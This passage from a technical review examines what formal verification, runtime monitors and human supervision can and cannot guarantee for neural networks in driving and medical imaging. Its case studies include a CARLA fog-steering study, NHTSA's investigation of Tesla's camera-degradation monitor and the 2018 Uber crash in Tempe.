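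Results also vary between networks with nearly the same accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. All reached about 99.4% accuracy. With ε = 0.007, α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points. The verifier stopped after five minutes, and an unproved image may still be robust, so some of this spread may reflect how easy each network is to verify. Either way, a manufacturer that retrains a network has to run the verifier again and may get a very different result.

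Queries can also let the weights vary, for example to cover the rounding from compressing a network. Tumlin and colleagues allowed every weight in one layer of a digit-reading network to move by 0.2% of the layer's range, which corresponds to storing the weights in 8 bits. They proved that the classification stayed the same for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 using an older method.

### Diagnostic networks

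Proofs about medical imaging networks are harder to get when the network's output is itself an image. Some diagnostic software labels every pixel of a chest X-ray as lung or not lung, so the verifier has to bound many thousands of outputs instead of a few. Tumlin and colleagues say exact verification fails for such networks and propose a probabilistic method instead.

The method runs the network on thousands of randomly disturbed inputs and uses the results to draw a region that should contain nearly all outputs. Tumlin's team used 9,230 random inputs per query for an object detector. This gave 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of further inputs drawn in the same way would give an output inside the region. Such a result is closer to the evidence from test miles than to a proof. By the formula behind the rule of three, 6,905 random inputs without a failure would support a similar statement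 about any fixed requirement. One disturbed X-ray in a thousand could still give an output outside the region, and these exceptions could easily include an adversarial example.

Full proofs are more realistic for small networks with few inputs. One VNN-COMP benchmark used two networks that classify sentences, one of which was trained on questions to medical chatbots. Each network has 128 ReLUs and receives a sentence as 30 numbers. The input set for each query was the smallest box containing a sentence and its rewordings, and the network had to put everything in the box into the same class. Across both networks, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 queries and found counterexamples for the other 647. (A counterexample here is a point in the box, and may not correspond to any real sentence.)

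Patient records are probably the most promising medical use of verification. A natural query is whether the predicted risk never falls as a laboratory value gets worse, and the benchmark on aircraft parts included rules of the same form. Six of the seven verifiers settled all 62 queries in that benchmark. Its networks had up to 800 inputs, so verifiers should be able to handle a risk model with a few hundred columns of patient data, at least for queries about small changes around one patient.

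### Steering through fog that nobody drove

VNN-COMP covers single runs of a network, whereas a steering network operates in a closed loop. Sasaki et al. explain that another competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for closed loops. As a shortcut, Ghalan and colleagues proved a property of the network's response to single images, then used the physics of the car to estimate the effect of that response on the road.

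They worked in the driving simulator CARLA, on a highway and on an urban arterial road with tighter bends. The car held a constant 20 miles an hour, so the network only had to steer. For each road, they trained two networks to copy a larger network of PilotNet's class. One was trained on clear-weather pictures alone, and the other on pictures of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial networks have 50,944 and 101,888. The largest has nearly as many ReLUs as the network it copied, which has about 107,000.

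A box of the usual kind, wide enough to contain a foggy picture, would also contain countless pictures that no camera could take. The team therefore rendered the road twice from the same position, once in clear weather and once in fog, and blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

In an even blend (s = 0.5), a pixel with brightness 0.2 in clear weather and 0.6 in fog has brightness 0.4. The verifier has one unknown, s, instead of thousands, so it can handle networks of this size. The proof applies to real fog only if such blends resemble it closely enough.

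On the arterial road, the team repeated this at 133 positions, one for every 1.6 seconds of driving. At each position, they divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound how far the network's steering could differ from its steering in clear weather.

They also needed a limit on this deviation. The car has 0.668 metres to spare on either side, and the formula for sideways drift gives the steering error that would use up this distance in a given time. The team chose 1.85 seconds, based on when cars on the highway began to leave their lane. The resulting tolerance is 0.84 degrees, or 0.0120 of the maximum steering angle of 70 degrees. They compared it with the average deviation over the whole lap, because errors that keep changing sign largely cancel. Calling a network certified means only that the proof showed this average stays within the tolerance for every combination of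 strengths along the road.

| Road | Trained on | Driven in | Furthest from lane centre (limit 0.67 m) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear weather | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear weather | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Highway | Clear weather | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Highway | All four | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Night | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes |
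| Arterial | Clear weather | Fog | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear weather | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear weather | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | All four | Fog | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | All four | Night | 0.30 m | No |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes |

(The table leaves out four clear-weather cases, which pass automatically because there is no disturbance.)

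The proofs and the drives agree in ten of the twelve cases. The six highway cases are weaker evidence because the team fitted the 1.85 seconds on that road, although the highway results stay the same over a fairly wide range of values. The arterial road is the fairer test, and the proofs and drives agree in four of its six cases.

The networks trained on all four conditions drove safely through full-strength fog and darkness on the arterial road, and no single strength would have pushed their average deviation past the tolerance. The two disagreements arise because some combinations of strengths would, if a different strength were chosen at each position to push the steering in the same direction. No ordinary drive would produce these combinations, but the set being verified includes them, so the verifier was correct not to certify the networks for it.

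Ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10^133 combinations. The team emphasizes this number and says nobody could drive or sample them all. But the positions don't affect one another in the calculation, so the worst average is the average of the worst deviation at each position, and 1,330 runs of the network on blended images would find the worst combination. The proof adds certainty about all the strengths between those ten.

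In full-strength fog on the arterial road, the network trained only on clear weather had an average deviation of 0.69 of the tolerance, so it would have passed a check at that strength alone. At s = 0.41 the deviation rose to 1.01. With low sun it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60. The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, and Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases.

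That conclusion doesn't follow from the drives. The car left its lane in full-strength fog, where the calculation put it comfortably within tolerance, so whatever happens at s = 0.41 can't have caused that. Nobody drove at the intermediate strengths, so there is no evidence yet that the car fails at them. The fog figure is also so close to the limit that shortening the assumed 1.85 seconds to 1.83 would bring it back within tolerance.

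A more likely explanation is that the average hides short errors. The tolerance is for an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the team compared it with an average over about three and a half minutes of driving. If the deviation were ten times the tolerance at five positions in a row and zero everywhere else, the average would be only 0.38 of the tolerance, yet the car would leave its lane in well under a second. The highway network trained on clear weather appears to show the same problem in low sun, since its average stayed within the tolerance at every strength but the car still left its lane. The one network that the team certified for a disturbance on the arterial road used almost all of its 0.67 metres.

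The team's first criterion, the largest deviation at any one position, had the opposite fault and rejected networks that drove cleanly. An average over a few seconds of road would lie between the two. The team could calculate this average with the same method, using positions closer together, and then check it by driving the car at s = 0.41.

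## What a proof about a network leaves open

A proof that a network's output is stable does not show that the output is correct. If a diagnostic network output "healthy" for every photograph, a verifier could immediately prove that no change to any photograph alters the output, but the network would miss every sick patient. The same kind of proof would be possible for a steering network that always outputs zero, although the car would leave the road at the first bend. That network would also pass the test in the CARLA study, which compared a network's steering in fog with its steering in clear weather, because the difference would always be zero.

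To guard against such networks, researchers usually measure verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that small changes can't alter the answer. But 8,105 of the 8,788 images in Gulshan's larger test set showed no referable disease, so the network that always answers "healthy" would score 92.2% on that set.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that a network can be robust at every possible picture only if it gives them all the same answer. Suppose a network gives different answers for two photographs, and a program gradually blends one into the other. The answer must switch at some point, and the pictures on either side of the switch are almost identical. Every useful network therefore fails some robustness query, so the value of a proof depends on which pictures it covers.

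Call the network in a proof N, the property P and the set of inputs S. Anyone who wants to conclude that a car or a diagnostic system is safe must also show that:

- S contains the pictures or records that the system will receive.
- A system whose network has property P behaves safely.
- The program in the car or the hospital computes the same function as N.
- Nobody has changed N since the proof.

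### Slight changes in brightness

Most robustness proofs cover all the images that can be made by changing each pixel of an original by at most ε. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend such proofs but begin with two complaints about them. The proofs cover too few images, because real changes can exceed ε. For example, researchers have used patches to make networks read stop signs as speed limit signs. The proofs also cover too many images, because they include those in which someone has adjusted every pixel separately, which would require complete control of the network's input. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that few developers use certified defences and that companies deploy networks without them.

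The sets of inputs that such proofs cover are small. In the earlier blending example, full fog raised a pixel's brightness from 0.2 to 0.6, so a proof with ε = 0.01 covers that pixel only up to 2.5% of full fog. Reversing the X-rays at Mount Sinai turned black pixels white, and a pedestrian who steps into the road changes hundreds of pixels by far more than 0.01.

A larger ε doesn't solve this. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, every picture is within ε of a plain grey one. A network that was robust at every picture would have to give them all the same answer as plain grey, like the network that always answers "healthy".

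Mangal and colleagues reply that pixel-level robustness is a minimal requirement. If noise too faint to see can change a diagnosis, the network is relying on something no doctor would accept as a reason. They also argue that nobody can formally define when two pictures look the same to a person, and that using a second network to judge this would only give an attacker another network to fool. The same mathematics also works for sets based on more meaningful quantities, such as the angle of a rotation.

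This is a good reason to reject a network that fails, but one that passes could still make mistakes in fog or with a new scanner. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which training for pixel-level robustness also helped networks handle unfamiliar data. If that holds generally, a proof gives some indirect evidence of how a network will perform in new conditions, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on the error rate there.

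### A network in place of the camera

Proving that a car or aircraft stays safe over time requires a description of which pictures its camera could take from each position. Nobody can write this description for a real camera, so researchers train a second network, called a generator, to produce the pictures.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second. A network uses a picture from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The generator receives a position, a heading and two extra numbers that allow for differences such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the estimating network gives a single network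 with four inputs, instead of the 128 needed for a picture.

The team divided the possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the range of steering angles the network could produce, and the equations of motion gave the cells the aircraft could enter next. The program marked every cell off the runway as unsafe, then repeatedly marked any cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked one. The aircraft can't leave the runway from any cell that remains unmarked. The team also proved that the aircraft moves towards the centre.

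The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. The training pictures came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists further simplifications: colour images of 200 by 360 pixels became grey images of 8 by 16, and a smaller network imitated the original generator. To measure the generator's coverage, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest match it could produce to each training picture. This tests whether the generator can reproduce the training data, but cannot reveal whether the data omitted something, such as another aircraft on the runway.

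In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied the same idea to a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel picture, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The grid has 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres a second of speed.

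One cell covers distances from 30 to 30.6 metres and speeds from 15 to 15.3 metres a second. If the verifier finds that the braking command there lies between 0.4 and 0.6 of the maximum, whatever picture the generator produces, the deceleration in the team's model of the car is between 4.69 and 5.77 metres per second squared. After one step of 0.05 seconds, the distance lies between 29.24 and 29.85 metres and the speed between 14.71 and 15.07 metres a second. The width of the speed range has grown from 0.3 to about 0.35 metres a second. The calculated range can keep growing in this way for up to 238 steps, until it includes collisions that can't happen. The team therefore also worked backwards from the collision, which settled 3,774 cells.

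The team used a generator from earlier work to classify all 10,000 cells. The car stops in time from every state in 6,536 of them and crashes from at least one state in the other 3,464. Most of those crashes are unavoidable, because in about 32% of the grid the car starts too close to stop in time even under full braking. In the model, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car at 30 metres a second needs 57 metres to stop.

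The most complete result is for an earlier generator, which produced the least realistic pictures. They scored 0.449 against simulated camera images on a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues built a better generator, which scored 0.823 on colour images and whose pictures vary with a few physical quantities, such as the lighting. They had settled 8,175 cells with it after 550 hours of computing on a graphics processor. They state that their guarantees hold for the generated pictures, and that no formal guarantee connects these to images from a camera.

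Proofs can also be easier to obtain for less accurate networks. In one comparison, a network that misjudged distances by 0.17 metres on average allowed proofs for only 10 cells in about ten hours, while one with an average error of 0.38 metres allowed 120. A developer who needs a proof therefore has a reason to choose the less accurate network.

The model of the car is another assumption. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts where nearby vehicles could be over the next moments, assuming fairly low speeds and a mass of 1,500 kilograms for every vehicle. To make predictions fast enough for use on the road, the method replaces the calculation with a trained neural network. The network's predictions may be accurate, but they aren't proofs, because the predicted range can be too narrow.

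### Certified mistakes

Even a proof about real pictures could establish the wrong property. Akinwande and colleagues require the car to stop before it reaches the obstacle. A car that always braked as hard as possible would meet this requirement whenever any car could, but it would endanger the traffic behind it.

In diagnosis, a stable answer can be wrong. The toy X-ray network that relies mainly on the metal marker outputs 0.2 for a patient with cloudy lungs and no marker. If each input can change by 0.05, the output can't rise above 0.25, well below the threshold of 0.5. A verifier would therefore certify that the network misses this patient under every such change. The same could happen with the eyes whose main sign of disease is new vessels. The further below the threshold a network's output is for such an eye, the easier it is to prove that small changes won't alter the answer.

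A verifier can check that a network's diagnosis is correct only if somebody already knows the correct diagnosis, as with test images. For a new patient, it can prove only that the network's answer is stable. Mangal and colleagues cite a study in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the images where they were robust, so a proof of stability may be some evidence that the diagnosis is right. Finding out how strong that evidence is for a given network requires testing the network on labelled images.

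### Rounding

A verifier usually proves something about a network computed with exact arithmetic, but the computers that run networks round their results. Single precision, a common number format, keeps about seven significant digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer rounds 16,777,217 down before subtracting. Double precision gives 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1 in either format. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, so a network can give slightly different outputs for the same picture.

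Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find inputs for which a verifier's robustness claims were false. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently in exact arithmetic than on a particular kind of computer, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. They argue that verifiers should analyse the network as it runs on the actual computer, which is much harder.

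Those networks were deliberate sabotage. For an honest developer, rounding matters mainly when a proof has little margin. If a verifier shows that the correct class always leads by at least 0.3, a rounding error of 0.0001 can't reverse the order. Still, Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed around rounding errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 verification contest, some tools gave counterexamples without the network's outputs, or with outputs that didn't match what the organisers got by running the networks. The organisers ignored the tools' outputs and used their own.

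Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found bugs in a certifier that Leino, a co-author of the defence of certification above, had developed with others. It calculates a number L that limits how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the picture changes. If the winning class leads by 3 and L is 2, no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the answer. (The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.)

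Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit-reading network and rescaled its weights while keeping its true robustness about the same. A bug then made the certifier calculate a value for L that was far too small. The certifier reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% on 10,000 test images, but the team found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. They also found a second bug and a rounding problem.

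They then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs about the code. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, which removes the rounding problem they had found, although they acknowledge that others remain. It handles only networks made of fully connected layers, but PilotNet begins with five convolutional layers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines certifiers of this type for networks that run in ordinary rounded arithmetic.

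### A new proof for every version

Running the verifier again after retraining a network may be practical. The braking proof took 1,043 hours on one graphics processor, and a hundred could finish it in half a day. But the new result may be much worse. In Le and Cao's experiment with random seeds, the share of images certified differed by as much as 83 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten digit-reading networks.

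If a developer trains ten networks and keeps the one with the most proofs, those proofs are still valid for the images they cover, but the network's advantage may not extend to new images. Le and Cao checked this by splitting their 100 test images into halves. For handwritten digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31. The lower figure is uncertain, with only ten networks and 50 images in each half, but it is a reason not to assume that a network's advantage on one set of images will hold on another.

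Mangal and colleagues recommend making certification part of training. Training then adjusts the weights so that a fast certifier can prove more about the network, and developers don't have to rely on a slow verifier succeeding afterwards. This should make each new version easier to certify, but each version still needs its own proof.

### Guarantees with a probability

When a network is too large for an exact proof, researchers often use conformal prediction instead. It needs no access to the weights, so the size of the network hardly matters. Suppose a network estimates distance in 99 pictures, and a developer ranks its errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 95th is 1.2 metres. If a hundredth picture comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is at most 1.2 metres is at least 95%.

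This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 100 pictures were equally likely to have come in any order. A picture from a new camera violates this assumption if the first 99 came from the old one. Successive frames of a video usually violate it too, and in a closed loop the network's commands affect which pictures come next.

The 95% is also an average over many repetitions, each with 100 newly drawn pictures. A particular set of 99 might give a limit that covers only 92% of future pictures. Tumlin and colleagues addressed this for an object detector by requiring 99.9% confidence as well as 99.9% coverage, and still settled each of three queries in about two minutes. But their samples were random disturbances within the set that a query described, so the guarantee applies to that artificial noise and not to the pictures a car would encounter on the road.

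A network can do well on average and still do badly on one group of pictures. If 95% of a car's pictures are taken in daytime, a limit that holds for 99% of those and only 19% of the pictures taken at night still holds for 95% overall. Even a limit that holds for 99.9% of pictures fails once every 50 seconds on average if the car takes 20 pictures a second. A single bad estimate may do no harm, but the guarantee doesn't rule out several in a row.

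Randomised smoothing gives a stronger guarantee. The program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and reports the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel, and at least 90% of all possible noisy copies would get the same answer. Then no change of size 0.64 or less, measured as for L above, can alter the most common answer. This limit allows a change of 0.64 in one pixel, or of 0.0064 in each of 10,000 pixels.

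The program estimates the 90% from a sample, so the only uncertainty is whether that estimate is right. Researchers usually require at least 99.9% confidence in it, according to Mangal and colleagues. If the estimate is right, the guarantee covers every change within the limit, including an attacker's, whereas conformal prediction allows exceptions. But the hospital has to run the slow, repeated version of the network, because the guarantee doesn't apply to a single run. The sampling takes so much computation that researchers typically evaluate these methods on only 1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

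### What tests can't sample

Defenders of formal verification can accept most of these limits and still argue that even a narrow proof covers every picture in S, which no test campaign can do. Suppose one picture in a trillion within S leads to a wrong answer. A test of a million random pictures would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker searching with backpropagation might find it quickly. Testing against known attacks isn't enough either, because somebody may invent a better one.

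Mangal and colleagues show that proofs can limit how far an attacker can lower a network's accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 95% of images correctly, and for 80% of all images a certifier also proves that changes up to ε can't alter the network's correct answer. Then an attacker limited to such changes can't push accuracy below 80%, whatever method they use. This guarantee holds on average for images from the same source, with some allowance for the size of the test set. It also assumes that changes up to ε never alter which answer is correct, which could be false for a very faint lesion.

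This argument is strongest when the concern is deliberate attacks, and weaker where failures are common enough for tests to find them. In the braking experiment, random sampling found most of the crashes, and every cell in which the search found no crash turned out to be safe. A sceptic could say that the proofs used over a thousand hours of computing to confirm what the tests had already suggested.

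But nobody knew this beforehand. The best earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided, of which 3,867 turned out to be safe and one contained a crash. Sampling could find that crash, but only the proofs could rule out others, at least for the pictures the generator can produce.

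## Runtime monitors and human supervision

When engineers can't prove enough about a network, they can add a simpler, separate runtime monitor and try to prove something about that instead. The monitor checks the network's answers while it is in use and can give a warning, reject an answer or hand over the decision. It only has to detect when an answer would be dangerous or unreliable, which doesn't require working out the right answer for every picture.

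### Limits on commands

The simplest monitor checks only the steering command, not the camera image. A car that takes a curve of radius r at speed v has a sideways acceleration of v²/r, so at any given speed, limiting the acceleration also limits PilotNet's output, 1/r. If engineers allow 3 metres per second squared, the output at 20 metres a second may be at most 3/400 = 0.0075. A command of 0.02, which suits a 50-metre bend taken slowly, would produce 8 metres per second squared at 20 metres a second, so the monitor reduces it to 0.0075. This check takes only a few lines of code, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods, and the result still holds after they retrain the network.

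The limit on 1/r, where r is the turning radius, prevents violent swerves but not slow drift. For the car in the study by Ghalan and colleagues, a steering error of one degree changes 1/r by about 0.0058. This is well below the limit of 0.0375 at 20 miles an hour, but the error soon takes the car out of its lane. Lowering the limit to 0.005 would catch the error, but the car could then not take bends with a radius under 200 metres.

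A fallback controller allows a stronger guarantee. In a Simplex architecture, the network drives while the fallback could still bring the car to safety, and the monitor switches to the fallback just before it no longer could. If the fallback takes half a second to act and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops a car travelling at 20 metres a second within 10 + 40 = 50 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch when a stationary obstacle is 52 metres away. Until then, the network can output anything that doesn't raise the speed, and the car will still stop in time.

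The guarantee depends on the car detecting the obstacle. If fog hides everything beyond 40 metres, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 17.7 metres a second or less, and the monitor has to detect the fog to impose that limit. The fallback also has to be safe, and stopping in a motorway lane may not be. For a diagnostic network, the fallback is usually a doctor. There is more time to hand over than in a car, but there may not be enough doctors.

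### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can detect fog by measuring how much a new image differs from the training images. Comparing pixels works poorly, so monitors usually compare the values computed by one of the network's later layers.

In the toy X-ray data, the cloudy patch x₁ and the metal marker x₂ were equal on every training film, so x₁ − x₂ was always 0. On a film with a patch and no marker, each value is ordinary on its own, but x₁ − x₂ is 1. A detector that tracks this difference would flag this patient, whom one of the toy networks misses.

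A detector of unfamiliar inputs can catch a combination that never occurred in the training data, but it can't catch faults that the network learned from that data. Asthmatics were ordinary patients in the pneumonia records of the 1990s, so a network that underrated their risk did so on familiar inputs. An eye with a few new blood vessels looks much like any other eye, so the detector may miss it. The detector may also reject every picture from a new camera, even if the network reads those pictures well.

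The detector is often a trained network too, and can behave unexpectedly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture was. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than photographs of animals and vehicles.

Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest a guard based on proofs. A program groups similar training examples that share a label, and a verifier finds a radius around the centre of each group within which the network's answer can't change. The guard then measures how far each new input is from the nearest centre. If that centre is (0.2, 0.9) and its radius is 0.3, the input (0.4, 0.8) is 0.22 away and gets the network's answer, while (0.7, 0.5) is 0.64 away and goes to the fallback. This could suit a network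 with a few inputs, but for photographs, the radii that verifiers can prove are so small that almost every new picture would probably fall outside them.

### Abstaining, and who pays for it

A classifier can also pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to clearing a diseased patient, 5 to an unnecessary referral, and 1 to having a doctor read the image. If the network gives a probability p of disease, the expected loss is 100p for clearing the patient and 5(1 − p) for referring them. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to clear patients below p = 0.01, refer them above 0.8, and ask the doctor about everyone in between. A conformal predictor can similarly abstain whenever more than one diagnosis remains possible. The rule assumes that the probabilities are right. If the network gives a diseased eye a probability of 0.001, the patient is cleared without a doctor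 reading the image.

Google's network for grading retinas also abstained when a photograph was too poor. Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied the effects in eleven Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%). Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't make fully dark. They were frustrated when the system rejected an image they could read themselves, because the patient then had to visit a specialist elsewhere. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared sending them on an unnecessary trip.

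Refusing to diagnose from a blurred photograph reduces the risk of a wrong diagnosis, but patients who can't make the journey, or who never have the photograph taken, get no diagnosis. Accuracy figures don't include these patients.

Later results from Thailand were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. The network's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs. Specialists still had plenty to do, because the programme referred 31.5% of the patients for disease, poor eyesight or an image that the system couldn't grade.

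### When fog blinds both

Suppose a network is wrong once in 1,000 demands, and its monitor stays silent in 1% of those cases. The rate of errors that nobody catches is

P(error) × P(silence, given an error) = 0.001 × 0.01

or 1 in 100,000. But the 1% has to apply to the errors the network really makes. If fog causes the errors and also blinds the monitor, so that it misses half of them, the rate is 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times higher.

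Even if fog causes only a tenth of the errors, the monitor misses 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9% of them overall. The rate of uncaught errors is then about 1 in 17,000, and 85% of them happen in fog.

Adding a monitor doesn't necessarily reduce testing. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the network's errors, engineers need to see it catch 299 errors without a miss. If the network makes one error per 1,000 demands, collecting that many takes about 299,000 demands. Showing with the same confidence that the network and monitor together fail less than once in 100,000 demands takes about 300,000 demands without a failure. A monitor can reduce testing if engineers can prove something about it or produce errors on purpose, but errors produced in a laboratory may not have the same causes as those on the road.

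False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If a network makes 100 errors in 100,000 outputs, and its monitor flags 99 of them but also flags 1% of the correct outputs, the monitor raises 999 false alarms, and about ten in eleven of its alarms are false. At PilotNet's 30 frames a second, that 1% rate would mean a false alarm about every three seconds. Developers therefore make the monitor less sensitive, so it misses more errors.

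### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver watches. The system uses only cameras to view the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, a monitor that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

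NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closes a preliminary evaluation of this monitor that began in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and is examining six more incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

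In these nine crashes, a single cause seems to have made both the driving software and its monitor fail, as in the fog calculation. The monitor's miss rate can't be calculated from the crashes alone, because a crash prevented by a timely warning is never reported, and nobody outside Tesla knows how often the monitor worked. There may also have been more than nine such crashes, because Tesla described gaps in its data that kept it from identifying them consistently.

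NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for the missing numbers, including how often the detector was right, missed a poor view or raised a false alarm, how many of its training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and how many miles the cars drove in each mode. The letter also asks what Tesla gave up in detection when it reduced false braking. It asks about a 2024 update, too, which turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA suspects the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known anything was wrong.

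Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA has not yet determined whether the monitor is defective. An engineering analysis can end in a recall or with no defect found, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to submit some of its answers, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), and in October Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. The public may never see the detector's counts, since Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the case page were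 fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

### The operator in Tempe

Tesla's monitor can only warn, so the driver is the last safeguard. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* examines a case in which that safeguard failed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes.

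The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. It was travelling at about 43 miles an hour and was more than 100 metres away when it detected her, and firm braking (7 metres per second squared) would have stopped it in 26 metres. But because of false alarms, Uber had programmed the software to wait a second before responding to an emergency. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter, and its system avoided the woman in 17 of them.

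Uber had thus switched off a simple, separate monitor and relied on a person, who was watching a video on her phone. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and that the unit testing the cars had no formal safety plan.

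Anyone would struggle to keep watching a machine that rarely fails. The 2020 PilotNet averaged 500 km between takeovers, so a supervisor travelling at 100 km an hour would wait five hours on average for each one, and might then have only a second or two to react. A better network can also make the supervisor less attentive. If the network's errors fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the bored driver misses 50% of them instead of 5%, the rate of uncaught errors stays at 1 in 20,000.

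Carmakers therefore add a camera that watches the driver, and this monitor also needs a threshold. According to Tesla's November release notes, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the new version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) can monitor attention in more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, but is less strict in the settings for faster driving. A year earlier, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, questioned Tesla about public statements that updates would reduce the need for driver attention. In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed the system was active.

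### Doctors who are paying attention

An attentive radiologist may still follow a wrong suggestion from a computer, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists, who had to assign each mammogram to a standard category of suspicion. The radiologists believed the suggested categories came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them and deliberately made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

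| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

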